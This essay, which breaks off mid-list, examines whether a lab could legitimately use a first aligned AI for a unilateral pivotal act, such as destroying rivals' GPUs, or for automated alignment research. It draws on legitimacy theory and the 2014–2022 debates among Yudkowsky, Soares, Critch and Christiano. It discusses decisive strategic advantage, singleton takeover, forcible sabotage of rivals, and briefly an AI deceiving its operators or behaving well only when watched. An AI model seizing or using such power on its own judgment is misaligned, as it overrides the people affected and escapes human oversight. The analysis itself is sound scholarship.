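# Political legitimacy of automated alignment research compared with unilateral pivotal acts

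## The two plans, and what makes power legitimate

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people give them and stay reliable as they become more capable. Some alignment researchers expect AI to outperform humans at almost all intellectual work, and fear that a misaligned system of that kind could kill everyone. Building one aligned system would not remove the danger, because many organisations own suitable chips and developers publish many of their methods, so a careless competitor could build a misaligned system months or years later. The first developer to succeed would therefore have to choose what to use its system for. It could use the system to stop everyone else from building such systems, or to work on alignment so that the stronger systems that follow are safe too.

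Under either plan, a small group would decide for several billion people who had no part in the decision. Whether such a group could have the right to do so is a question of political legitimacy. Philosophers have debated legitimacy for centuries, mainly in relation to kings and parliaments and, more recently, the World Trade Organization.

### Two uses for an aligned AI

A pivotal act is an action, made possible by AI, that is large enough to prevent later AI projects from causing catastrophe. The standard example, "burn all GPUs", comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill humanity. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips developers use to train and run large AI models. In the example, an AI builds microscopic machines that spread across the world and find and destroy these chips, so that no rival can train dangerous AI. Yudkowsky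 does not advocate this. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power any pivotal act would need, and he expects the real candidates to be socially unacceptable to discuss.

An act is unilateral when one actor decides on it alone, without authorisation from those it affects. Whether it is forceful is a separate question, since an international body with a mandate could also destroy chips, and that act would be pivotal and forceful but not unilateral. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), a critique of such plans by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, counts as force any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. Critch's examples, none of which need injure anybody directly, are hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, generating mass media campaigns to shut them down, and threatening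 them until they close.

The term has also had a wider meaning. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, applies it to good events that "upset the current gameboard". In one of its examples, which involves no attack on anyone, an AI scans fifty human researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them roughly 190 years of working time in a calendar week. They might still fail to solve alignment, but the step counts as pivotal in the entry because it would change the odds so much. Under this meaning, a large enough research effort is itself a pivotal act, so the two plans are no longer distinct. They remain distinct under the narrower meaning, which requires the act itself to stop later projects.

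Automated alignment research uses AI systems to do the research that makes more capable AI systems safe and reliable. Suppose a laboratory (a company that develops leading models) wants to know whether its new model behaves well only when testers are watching. A research system could propose an experiment, write the code, train a few small models to have that fault, try several detection methods, and report which ones worked. Human researchers, or other AI systems they trust, then check the result. A method that passes is used in training the next model, which may then take over more of the research, all without anyone needing to interfere with a rival's computers.

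The research system still has to obey somebody. An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is. If it had the skill, such a system would look for flaws in a safety method or in a competitor's network security, depending on which its operators requested. The controller is the person or body that can decide what the research system works on, who may use it and what developers train it to obey. This could be a chief executive, a board or a government ministry, and in practice several of them might each make some of these decisions.

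A controller might also acquire a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough for its holder to impose their will on everyone else. Anyone able to destroy every rival's chips presumably has one. But a holder could have this advantage and never use it, and much of the argument about automated research concerns that possibility.

### Five tests for a claim to power

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the sociological sense to Max Weber, who found the sources of that belief in tradition, the charisma of rulers and trust in legal procedure. A laboratory with an admired founder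 could have plenty of sociological legitimacy and no right to rule. Opinion polls can measure what people believe about an institution's legitimacy, but they cannot settle whether it has the right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane point out that disputes over the World Trade Organization's legitimacy are normally about that right, not about who believes in it.

Good results are not enough to make power legitimate either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher John Simmons's distinction between the case for having states at all and a particular state's right to command obedience. Similarly, an argument that somebody must stop dangerous AI projects or automate safety research does not show that a particular company may do it.

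Buchanan and Keohane think legitimacy must be a lower standard than justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can all support. A legitimate institution must not persist in violating basic human rights, must deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would deliver much better, and must roughly do what it claims to do. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these conditions, so Buchanan and Keohane also require consent, accountability and openness. Their work and the encyclopedia suggest five questions to ask of any plan for using powerful AI, though neither source lists them as tests.

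A plan's legitimacy depends partly on whom it coerces without their consent. John Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. Buchanan and Keohane apply a weaker version to international bodies, presuming them illegitimate unless rights-respecting democracies continue to consent to them. They do not require unanimity, because that would give tyrannies a veto. Consent must also be voluntary, and a weak country that joins the World Trade Organization because staying out would hurt it too much has hardly chosen freely. Simmons argues that only actual consent makes a power legitimate. In his view, theories like those of Immanuel Kant and John Rawls, which rest on what people could accept under suitable conditions, show at most that a power is morally justified. The same objection applies to a developer who claims that everyone would agree to the plan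 if they understood the danger.

Authorisation differs from consent because it comes from a body with the standing to give it, not from the person affected. A court can send a thief to prison without his agreement, under a law that a legislature passed. The test is therefore who authorised the plan, and by what steps. The steps matter because each one can weaken the mandate. Buchanan and Keohane observe that in a modern state the chain from citizen to official can grow so long that the popular will has only a nominal effect, and international institutions lengthen the chain further. Democratic theorists in the tradition of Jean-Jacques Rousseau go further and accept a decision as legitimate only if the people it concerns could take part in making it as equals.

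The accountability test is about who can remove the power holder. Buchanan and Keohane argue that accountability requires standards that the power holder must meet, information that lets others apply them, and sanctions for failure. Removal is the sanction that a power holder can least easily accept and carry on as before. It also matters who can impose it. In their example, the World Bank was highly accountable to its biggest donors, but this didn't guarantee a hearing to the people its rules affected. They also want outsiders to be able to contest the standards. Otherwise, a power holder that sets its own standards can choose ones it is sure to meet.

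Publicity requires that information about an institution's reasons be reasonably easy to obtain and understand, and that it reach people with the means and motive to use it, so publishing documents is not enough. Institutions must also justify their most consequential policies in public and leave time for critics to respond. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that refuses to do this to a seller who will not let a mechanic inspect a used car, since the buyer may reasonably assume the worst. They grant that openness has drawbacks, and quote the political scientist David Stasavage, who found that negotiators who bargain in public tend to posture, which makes a breakdown more likely. They therefore propose a strong presumption of openness that good reasons can rebut.

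Reversibility, meaning whether people can undo a decision afterwards, goes furthest beyond the sources. Buchanan and Keohane require that institutions be able to revise their goals and the terms on which they answer to others, because nobody yet knows what those ought to be. They are writing about rules, but the reasoning extends to physical acts because a right to revise a decision is of little use once the decision has closed off the alternatives. A legislature can repeal a regulation by a vote, but replacing the world's AI chips would take years of manufacturing, and a training run that permanently fixed whose instructions all later systems obey might leave nobody able to repeal anything.

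These standards don't fit AI perfectly. Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies like the International Monetary Fund, which issue rules over decades and rarely use force themselves. A laboratory is not that kind of body, and burning chips does not amount to issuing a rule. But Keohane later adapted the standards to places that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public. AI is closer to that case, since no world electorate exists that could vote on either plan.

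Buchanan and Keohane treat their substantive criteria as considerations that add up. They allow that an institution that fails one or two might still be legitimate if the alternative were grim enough and it could correct the fault. Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have raised a harder question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open. They ask whether a non-democratic decision could be legitimate if the threat to people's lives were enormous, the evidence for what to do were robust, and the democratic process were failing to act. The entry's examples are climate change and pandemics, and someone who believes that AI may soon kill everyone will be inclined to add AI. The requirement for robust evidence is demanding, because it covers what would work as well as how bad the danger is.

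### Interference and domination

All five questions apply to power that somebody uses. It is less obvious how to judge power that its holder does not use, and the comparison between the two plans depends heavily on that judgment.

Suppose a waitress works at the only café in a small town. The owner can dismiss her on the spot for any reason or none, and she has no savings and nowhere else to work. He happens to be kind, and in ten years he has never sacked anyone or threatened to. Is she free?

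In the tradition for which Isaiah Berlin gave the standard statement, people are free in the "negative" sense to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. The owner has not interfered with hers, so she is free with respect to him. Philip Pettit disagrees. He is the leading modern philosopher of republicanism, a school of thought named after the Roman republic. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Republicanism* (2003), describes a position like hers as domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, whether or not it does. She escapes ill treatment through the owner's goodwill or her own luck. She has to watch his moods, and she may think twice before contradicting him.

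Now suppose a new law gives her a notice period and a tribunal to appeal to, and the owner behaves exactly as before. On the negative view, her freedom has not grown, because he wasn't interfering with her before the law either. On Pettit's view it has, because he now has less power to interfere with her as he pleases. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* recounts that Joseph Priestley made the political version of this complaint in 1769. Although Britain governed its American colonies lightly, he argued, a power that could compel them to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last.

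Critics since William Paley in 1785 have suspected that domination is just a roundabout name for insecurity. On this reading, the waitress is troubled only by the chance that the owner will interfere one day, and if that chance is tiny, her complaint is too. Pettit replies that interference can be made unlikely by finding a master with an exceptionally good character or by limiting what the master can do, and that only the limits make her free. If the critics are right, showing that the controller of a powerful AI is trustworthy would answer most of the worry. If Pettit is right, it would answer none of the complaint about domination, though it might be welcome for other reasons.

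Pettit objects only to arbitrary power, and republicans disagree about what makes power arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main answers. On the procedural account, power is not arbitrary when it is reliably controlled by effective rules that everyone concerned knows about, even when circumstances change. A promise that the power holder can drop under pressure would not qualify. On the democratic account, the affected people must themselves control the power, directly or indirectly. Strict rules that bind a controller from outside could therefore satisfy the procedural account even if the public had no say in them, but they would not satisfy the democratic account.

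One can accept that domination matters and still think that interference matters too. Domination comes in degrees, and republican freedom is one good among several. Few people would choose to live under rules that dictated every detail of their day, however fair and well known those rules were, and some republicans conclude from this that non-interference has a value of its own. Anyone who counts both domination and interference against a plan still has to decide how to weigh them.

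If only interference wrongs people, the research plan comes out better, at least on the consent test, because burning rivals' chips interferes with their property on a vast scale, while running experiments in one's own data centre coerces nobody. Threats, the last method on Critch's list, would count as interference on most definitions, but a capacity that its holder never mentions would not. If domination wrongs people too, the comparison also depends on what the research system would enable its controller to do. If it gave the controller a decisive strategic advantage that no rule or outside body held in check, everyone else would be in roughly the same position relative to the controller as the waitress is to the owner, even if the controller never coerced anyone.

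## The case for a unilateral act, 2014 to 2022

The case for a pivotal act does not depend on anyone's permission. Its proponents believed that everyone would die unless somebody acted, and that nobody with the authority to act would do so in time. The best-known proponents worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded. They developed the argument publicly in 2021 and 2022, but it included an older idea that a single AI project could get far enough ahead to stop all the others.

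### How one project could stop the rest

A unilateral act might produce what Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, called a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a machine that guaranteed security while people hardly noticed it. Any of these could solve problems that a world of rival powers cannot, and Bostrom lists dangerous arms races first. He predicted that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, but he also described how badly one could turn out.

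His book *Superintelligence* (2014) explains how an AI project might reach that position with only a modest lead. Suppose a project needs a year to take its AI from human level to far beyond it, and its closest rival is six months behind. Suppose also that it takes nine months to reach the point where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than all the humans working on it, and only three months to do the rest. Although the two efforts overlap, the leader finishes in month twelve, three months before the rival reaches that point. The leader then has a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom thinks it could use to disable the competing projects and make its control permanent. A six-month lead is well within the historical range. By his rough figures, the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union was 49 months for the fission bomb and four months for launching a satellite.

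Bostrom also uses the atomic bomb to illustrate what the leader in a technology race might do. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power, and Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated using or threatening a first strike to keep it that way. The American government tried bargaining with the Baruch plan of 1946, under which it would have given up its monopoly and put nuclear technology under a United Nations agency, with no vetoes for the great powers on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that the other members could easily outvote him. In *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article based on Bostrom's chapter, Walker imagines a digital version in which a dominant nation persuades the others to give up their own AI for the sake of global unity, though it is hard to say how voluntary their agreement would be.

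In the discussion under Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group for the book, one participant asked whether people would accept a friendly AI waging war on a secret rival project. Another replied that the AI would only need to interfere with the rival's hardware, and that "containment" or "sabotage" would be a better word than "war".

### The argument in four premises

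The term "pivotal act" spread later. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* dates its author's first encounter with the term to 2020 and its wider use to late 2021, when MIRI published a series of conversations about AI risk. Arbital's definition, which MIRI's circle used, covers actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is strict because researchers are tempted to stretch it. Arbital gives the example of an applicant for safety funding who would rather write about unemployed truck drivers, and who argues that unemployment slows growth, which makes countries hostile, which makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. An act that raised the probability of a good outcome from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

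The definition of a pivotal act has no condition about who performs the act or by what right. One listed candidate is preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally with "only acceptable amounts of collateral damage", but the entry does not specify who would have to find the damage acceptable.

The arguments that someone must carry out such an act are spread across several texts, and Yudkowsky asked readers of the 2021 conversations not to call any one of them his main argument. Together they amount to four premises.

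1. **Several actors will soon be able to build lethal AI.** *AGI Ruin* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's) gives a rough figure: two years after the first actor can destroy the world, five others can. As chips and methods improve, weaker and weaker actors join them.
2. **One careful actor's restraint does not stop the others.** Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is perfectly safe, and that building one would not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Even if every large actor held back, he thinks, this would only buy time unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere.
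3. **No human institution will stop them in time.** In 2021 Yudkowsky said he knew of nothing that people could do without very powerful AI that would prevent the disaster.
4. **No weak act suffices.** An AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop everyone else.

It follows that whoever has such an AI first must use it for something drastic while few others have one. In the first conversation of the series, Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss how long that period might last. Yudkowsky's best case was three months to two years, and even that assumed many other social difficulties had been resolved.

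The argument for the premise about weak acts starts by supposing that some use of AI is harmless and would still stop every careless developer. If people could do the same thing unaided, they should do it now. If they can't, it is because other people of roughly equal ability are working against them, and overcoming those people takes a dangerous AI, one that can find strategies its operators could not. Yudkowsky's example of a weak act is releasing a chatbot on Twitter to offer scientifically literate arguments about everything, which he thinks would be "cool" but would not stop the dangerous laboratories.

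The reasoning is weaker if danger and usefulness come in degrees. A system might do a thousand hours of ordinary legal or technical work overnight, which its operators could not match, without having an idea they could not follow. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a related point in the last log of the series, while he and Yudkowsky were going through a summary of the argument. Shah wrote that many partial safeguards would raise the level of intelligence at which an AI became lethal, perhaps far enough to leave room for a useful act below it. He also expected developers to coordinate to some extent on avoiding the riskiest things. Yudkowsky expected neither, and the exchange gave them no way to measure who was right.

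### Why the least dangerous act

Anyone who accepts the premises still has to choose an act. Yudkowsky wanted the "least dangerous, most easily aligned" one that would work. An AI able to stop every other project could also kill everybody, and its makers could not learn from a failed attempt. Each extra ability the act requires is another thing they have to get right the first time. According to Arbital, the central question for anyone designing a limited AI is which act would let the builders leave out the most dangerous abilities.

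By that standard, Yudkowsky's own example of melting all the world's GPUs is a poor choice. The tiny machines would have to copy themselves and find their targets in the open air, which involves many complications, and someone would have to align the AI's handling of each one. He told Ngo that he had a different act in mind, which he didn't name, that was easier to align but also politically unacceptable. He used melting GPUs as a stand-in so that he could discuss the power required without proposing anything he meant to do.

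Ngo suggested another act, having the AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. He reasoned that this looked like solving intellectual problems, and that an AI trained to understand the world might have little tendency to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky thought it more dangerous than engineering microscopic machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both worse skills for an untrusted system to have. When Ngo asked about an AI that only proved theorems, Yudkowsky said he would drop everything else to pursue it if proofs alone could save the world, but he saw little overlap between proving theorems and solving alignment. He later told Shah that asking for a safe AI to do alignment research was like asking for water that isn't wet.

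The two plans were already competing in 2021, and the dispute in these exchanges was over which was more likely to kill everyone. Ngo did not recommend research because of its lack of coercion, nor did Yudkowsky reject it for lacking a mandate. Choosing the least dangerous act also raises a problem for legitimacy, because the act that is easiest to align may not be the one that uses the least force. If destroying a rival's data centre takes less psychological insight than persuading the rival to close it, destroying it is the better choice by this standard.

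### Soares on power and restraint

The objection about legitimacy came up often enough that Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote a reply. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* (Soares, 2022) addresses whether a small part of humanity should have so much control over its fate. Soares concedes that in an ideal world, a competent worldwide collaboration would manage the arrival of AGI. Since none exists, he writes, the task of preventing catastrophe "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero". He supports modest efforts at coordination, but he thinks a single global project is out of reach and doubts that a committee would do the job well anyway.

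He then limits what the actor may do. He considers it morally imperative that no individual, company, government or other small group directly decide how the future goes, and he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had permanently fixed their morality. In his view, the actor should remove the immediate danger, make no lasting decisions under pressure, and then pass the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral growth. He rules out an immediate binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future because he thinks it would not work.

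In *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees that humanity needs a large change of course but objects to getting it all from a single actor. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, also disputed parts of Yudkowsky's case in 2022. Soares's reply should still be tested on its own terms. He argues from necessity that the emergency excuses the actor's lack of authorisation, but only for the purpose of ending the emergency.

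### When necessity excuses

Suppose a bus driver faints on a mountain road and a passenger seizes the wheel. She has no licence to drive a bus and nobody asked her to, but few people would blame her if she stopped the bus safely. More people would blame her if the driver had only been resting his eyes at a red light, if a relief driver had been standing beside her, if she had drugged the driver, or if she had driven on to her own village instead of stopping.

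The danger has to be real, and the actor needs good grounds for thinking so. How much it may do depends on how likely disaster is otherwise. In *AGI Ruin*, to show how little he asks of alignment, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He adds that anyone who got that far could probably reduce the risk below 5 per cent. At the limit of what he would accept, a 50 per cent chance of killing exactly one billion people means 500 million expected deaths. If only lives count, someone who is sure that all eight billion people will otherwise die should accept that risk. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent expects 400 million deaths from doing nothing, and should refuse. A laboratory that acted alone would be imposing its own estimate on people who hold very different ones.

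A developer considering a unilateral act would also need grounds for thinking its own system was safe. Soares thinks that by far the most likely outcome is that developers fail at alignment and everyone dies. If most attempts would end in disaster, a developer that has never aligned such a system has a much weaker excuse for acting alone.

The case for a unilateral act also assumes that no institution could act in time. A commenter on the essay argued that states could reach agreement in time. Rob Bensinger, who had helped Soares edit the essay, answered that most hopes for governance seemed to need about fifty years, when the world might have five or only one. The commenter thought fifty was too pessimistic. Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1968 and states signed it in 1972, while New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, took about two years.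 The commenter also said that the ideas behind the nuclear agreements of 1972 went back to about 1960, so agreements can take longer than these dates suggest. Still, the examples weaken the premise that institutions would be too slow. Yudkowsky's period of three months to two years begins when the first actor has AGI, and diplomats can start before then. A developer who has not seriously tried to get an agreement beforehand cannot easily argue that there is no time for one. MIRI later turned to arguing for a treaty.

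The passenger's excuse also depends on how she came to be at the wheel. Soares's phrase about finding oneself at ground zero suggests an accident, but a laboratory gets there by spending years and a great deal of money building the technology. Its leaders can reply that others would have built it anyway, and if so the emergency is not wholly their doing, but they still chose to put themselves in that position. Several laboratories may make the same choice, each regarding the others as reckless. If being in that position were enough to justify a unilateral act, all of them would be justified in attacking one another.

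### What would hold the actor to the limit

Suppose all these conditions hold, and a laboratory stops its rivals and is then meant to hand over control. The police will eventually stop a bus passenger who takes the wheel and drives on past the next lay-by, but nobody could stop a group with a decisive strategic advantage from keeping control.

Soares gives several reasons for expecting restraint. He thinks people able to solve alignment will have shown unusual competence and sanity, and that these go together with a willingness to give up power. He also thinks most people, on reflection, would prefer to leave room for moral progress. The alignment researchers he knows take egalitarianism for granted and are already working on how to hand the decision over. This is his impression of a small community, and it may well be accurate, but the researchers might not be in charge. The physicists'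 views did not determine how the atomic bomb was used, for example. *Superintelligence* notes that scientists and engineers created the bomb but the military controlled it, under a government that answered to an electorate of about one tenth of the world's adults.

Even if the right people were in charge, their restraint would depend on their character. In Pettit's terms, they would be kind masters, and the rest of humanity would remain dominated for as long as those in charge could change their minds. Bostrom notes that rivals may normally overtake a bad state or intervene in it, and its people may leave for somewhere better. These checks would not apply to a singleton, which might last forever if it had good enough surveillance.

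The mandate also has no obvious end. Manufacturers could replace melted chips within years, so the actor would have to keep stopping them until the danger had passed, and would itself decide when that was. It would presumably also choose the process that took over, and choosing between, say, a world parliament and a panel of philosophers would give it a lot of influence over what followed. A limited AI of the kind Arbital discusses would help only in part, because its operators could give it another task after it finished the first.

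Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, an institution that fails a test may still be legitimate if the alternative is grim and the institution can correct the fault. For a pivotal act, someone other than the actor would have to be able to insist on the correction. A laboratory could publish its terms in advance and give an outside body the means to shut its system down. But this would warn its rivals, and if the body included their governments, it might block the act. Yudkowsky would not name the act he had in mind, so no outsider could have agreed to its limits beforehand or known afterwards whether he had kept to them.

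## The objection to coercing rivals and governments, 2022

Critch's main complaint about pivotal acts, in April 2022, concerned the years before the act, when a laboratory has only planned to stop its rivals by force. During those years it must hire people, raise money and deal with governments, and it will lose some of its staff to other companies. Defenders of a pivotal act, including Soares, wrote mostly about the act and its aftermath.

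### Harm done before anyone acts

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch asks readers to imagine recruiting for a project that plans a pivotal act. Recruits would have to favour, or at least tolerate, hostility towards everybody outside it. He predicts that they would struggle to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which would start to avoid them. Hostility would also develop within the team as it grew, because its members would no longer all know each other and a newcomer who questioned the plan might look like a future defector. If the team came to control a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use the system before competitors could defend themselves, and might act rashly.

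The plan would also change how rivals behave. Suppose a company is a few months behind the leader, and its engineers want another six months of safety testing. The company would lose some customers by waiting if the leader only means to sell a better product, but it could lose everything, including the chance to try its own ideas about safety, if the leader means to destroy its data centres. Critch expects such companies to take more risks. He also expects them to fear for their physical safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and hurt people nearby. They would learn of the plan because staff change jobs. Critch adds in *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that even the leader's own chief executive would have reason to worry, because developers who are willing to attack other companies for the greater good might "slip out with a thumb drive" and turn an AI on their employer.

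Critch gives no example of a laboratory that suffered any of this. His predictions rest on a general sense of how organisations behave. They seem plausible, but companies also race for money and prestige, so it is hard to tell how much worse the intention to carry out a pivotal act would make things. The leading laboratories, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to him to hold the pivotal-act philosophy, and he was writing for people around them. He had heard the argument for forcible shutdown from dozens of people, and when he pressed them, at least a dozen meant it. Others were joking, though he worried that outsiders could not tell the difference.

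These harms would count against the plan even for someone who didn't care who has the right to rule. But they also bear on domination. Once the rivals know of the plan, they have to watch the leader's moods, much as the waitress watches her employer's, and they start to act differently long before anyone touches their hardware.

### From danger to force

Critch accepts much of the case for a pivotal act, including the premise that somebody will probably build a lethal AGI if the first group to build a safe one allows every other project to continue. But he would change "the group allows" to "the world allows". It then no longer follows that the group should build weapons against other developers' hardware, unless one also assumes that the group must do everything itself.

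Critch's alternative starts before anyone has AGI. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, and it can demonstrate them to influential, neutral outsiders who had not believed such things were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch expects technology companies to contribute advice and infrastructure, and he does not want to leave the matter to governments alone. He claims only that one company need not do all the work or make all the judgments.

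A commenter on the post doubted the premise, asking whether a safe leading AI could protect people while other projects carried on. It might distribute vaccines against engineered viruses, shut down any AI that attacked people, or help rivals reach compromises, all without sabotage or a worldwide ban. But the commenter later conceded that a careful project might fall behind less cautious ones because safety takes time and money, and it would then lose the lead that its protection depended on.

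Critch accepts that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he rejects the idea that companies developing AGI should be the ones planning to build them. Similarly, most people want a fire service that may break down doors, but would be alarmed if a building firm claimed the same right over its competitors' sites.

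Critch's two emergencies are an AGI that has leaked onto the internet and "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely", so he is prepared to coerce a government as well as a company. He rejects B because of the racing and the fear, and because it is dangerous to rely on an AGI to carry out an invasion when it might be deceiving its operators. He does not say who would hold the devices on humanity's behalf, or who would decide that a nation was irresponsible. His distinction therefore depends on authorisation, but he does not explain how anyone would obtain it.

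The post originally referred to evidence that could support "legitimate global regulatory efforts". One commenter agreed that others would notice a laboratory's attempt to stop them and get angry, but objected to the word "legitimate". The commenter gave the hypothetical example of somebody developing a COVID test in 2020. A critic might complain that the test did not work, that it had side effects, that the regulator had not approved it, or that the developer's employer had forbidden it. Calling the test illegitimate would blur these complaints together, as if each implied the rest. The commenter also associated the word with a managerial class that uses it to attack whatever it dislikes. Critch called this his favourite feedback on the post so far, and changed the text to refer to regulatory efforts from "a broader base of consensual actors".

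The new wording is more specific, but it's unclear whose consent it covers. The consensual actors appear to be those who take part in regulating. A company they close against its will hasn't consented, any more than it would have to a pivotal act, and neither has the irresponsible nation. The broader base mainly improves authorisation, since more people decide and some of them may have a mandate to do so.

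Elsewhere in the comments, Critch treated consent as a matter of degree. A reader had suggested that technical and political ability can partly replace each other. In the reader's view, someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, a ruler with unlimited political power would need no technical skill, and any realistic plan must combine the two. Critch replied that technical ability mostly helps an actor do the most good alone, while political ability mostly helps preserve "coordination boundaries and consent norms". He had considered writing about the best available trade-offs between those aims. Simmons, who insists on actual consent, would presumably reject such trade-offs.

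### Many acts instead of one

In June 2022 Critch named his alternative a "pivotal process", in which many people and institutions bring about a pivotal outcome through many acts. A pivotal outcome is a change large enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. His example of such an outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. He asks readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that this would be enough.

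It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the system on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each supplied a part, for example with one designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory. Both would produce the same machines.

Critch claims that the process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece. He also thinks it is easier in some respects, since the participants would not keep alarming everyone else, and no laboratory would have to fill its staff with people who think like "villains", a term he takes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The process would need a great deal of coordination, and Critch doesn't claim that humanity will manage it. It would do better on consent and reversibility if the participants have a real choice. A government could wait to see how the first emitters performed, refuse to install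 its own, or install them and later take them down.

Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused to submit. He also asked whether AI drones would kill leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He said he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's proposal sounded gentler only because it was vaguer.

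Another commenter, who worked on hardware and software systems, asked what the network would do if it were in the United States and the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia. The commenter suspected that a non-nuclear pulse weapon would in practice be something like a missile. Twenty states could agree to install the system and then end up firing on a twenty-first. It might still be better for twenty states to make that decision than for one company to, but sharing the decision does not reduce the force required.

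Rob Bensinger made a different complaint in the same discussion. He wrote that people should obviously choose a process if it turned out to be the most promising option, but that they should not rule out acts before looking. He expected that something fairly local and sudden would be necessary. He also feared that adding institutions would slow down the most careful developers when they had the least time, and that flaws would be harder to notice in proposals with many steps. His example of misplaced caution was the FDA's ban on COVID tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm from faulty tests but caused much more harm through the lack of testing. Similarly, a laboratory that refuses to consider a pivotal act may become less dangerous while everyone remains at risk from other laboratories.

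Bensinger also objected to treating part of the subject as villainous and unfit for discussion. He guessed that most people who thought a pivotal act necessary already kept quiet about it. This is a serious point for anyone who thinks such plans should be public, because a taboo would hide the plans from the people they affect without stopping them.

A commenter on the other side thought that the concept of a pivotal act had narrowed the range of measures people considered. Under its strict definition, a programme with an 80 per cent chance of persuading a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously would not count. Yet several such measures might together change the path of AI development, even if none was decisive alone.

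### Whether governments would listen

All of this depends on persuading outsiders in time. One commenter on the April post wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter explained that people who discuss pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, in which most organisations are not worried about extinction from AI. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations does not help if they have no way to make the United Nations care. The commenter shared Critch's dislike of advocating unilateral aggression, and thought its supporters were simply more pessimistic than Critch about persuading institutions.

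Wentworth gave the pessimists their best example, gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus so that it can spread more easily or cause worse disease. He pointed out that the world had not banned this work despite plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations, and questioned whether demonstrations of frightening AI would do any better. In an exchange under the heading *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, he added that Critch had listed the difficulties of aiming for a unilateral act without trying to show that they were greater than the difficulty of getting every major government to act jointly. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act while ignoring the effects of the intentions that had to come before it. Both points are fair, but neither writer made the comparison that would settle the matter.

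Soares shared the pessimism in his essay *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. A warning shot is a smaller disaster that alerts people to the risk of a larger one. A commenter replied that the poor response to COVID should lower one's opinion of governments only if one had thought them rational and quick. The response did not prove governments hopeless, but anyone relying on them still needed a plausible account of how they would come to act.

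About a year later, Wentworth returned to *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* and softened his position slightly. He wrote that he should probably lose some credit as a forecaster, though not necessarily much. Governments had still not banned research into more capable AI, and he did not expect them to, but they had moved "marginally closer" to stopping it.

### Christiano on research and hard power

Paul Christiano was nearly as pessimistic about governments as some defenders of the pivotal act. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), his response to *AGI Ruin*, he grants that the world may react to a recognised danger "in a totally unproductive way". A policy of not building powerful AI would need the kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was smaller. In 2019 he had thought humanity had about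 an even chance of rising to such a challenge, but the pandemic lowered his confidence. He still rejected pivotal acts, in his fifth and sixth numbered disagreements.

The fifth disagreement is that the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act "seems misguided". Aligned AI can shorten the period of danger in three ways, none of which has to be decisive alone:

1. **Advancing alignment research**, so that developers can make the next systems safe.
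2. **Demonstrating the risk** of unaligned AI convincingly.
3. **Consuming the "free energy"** that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

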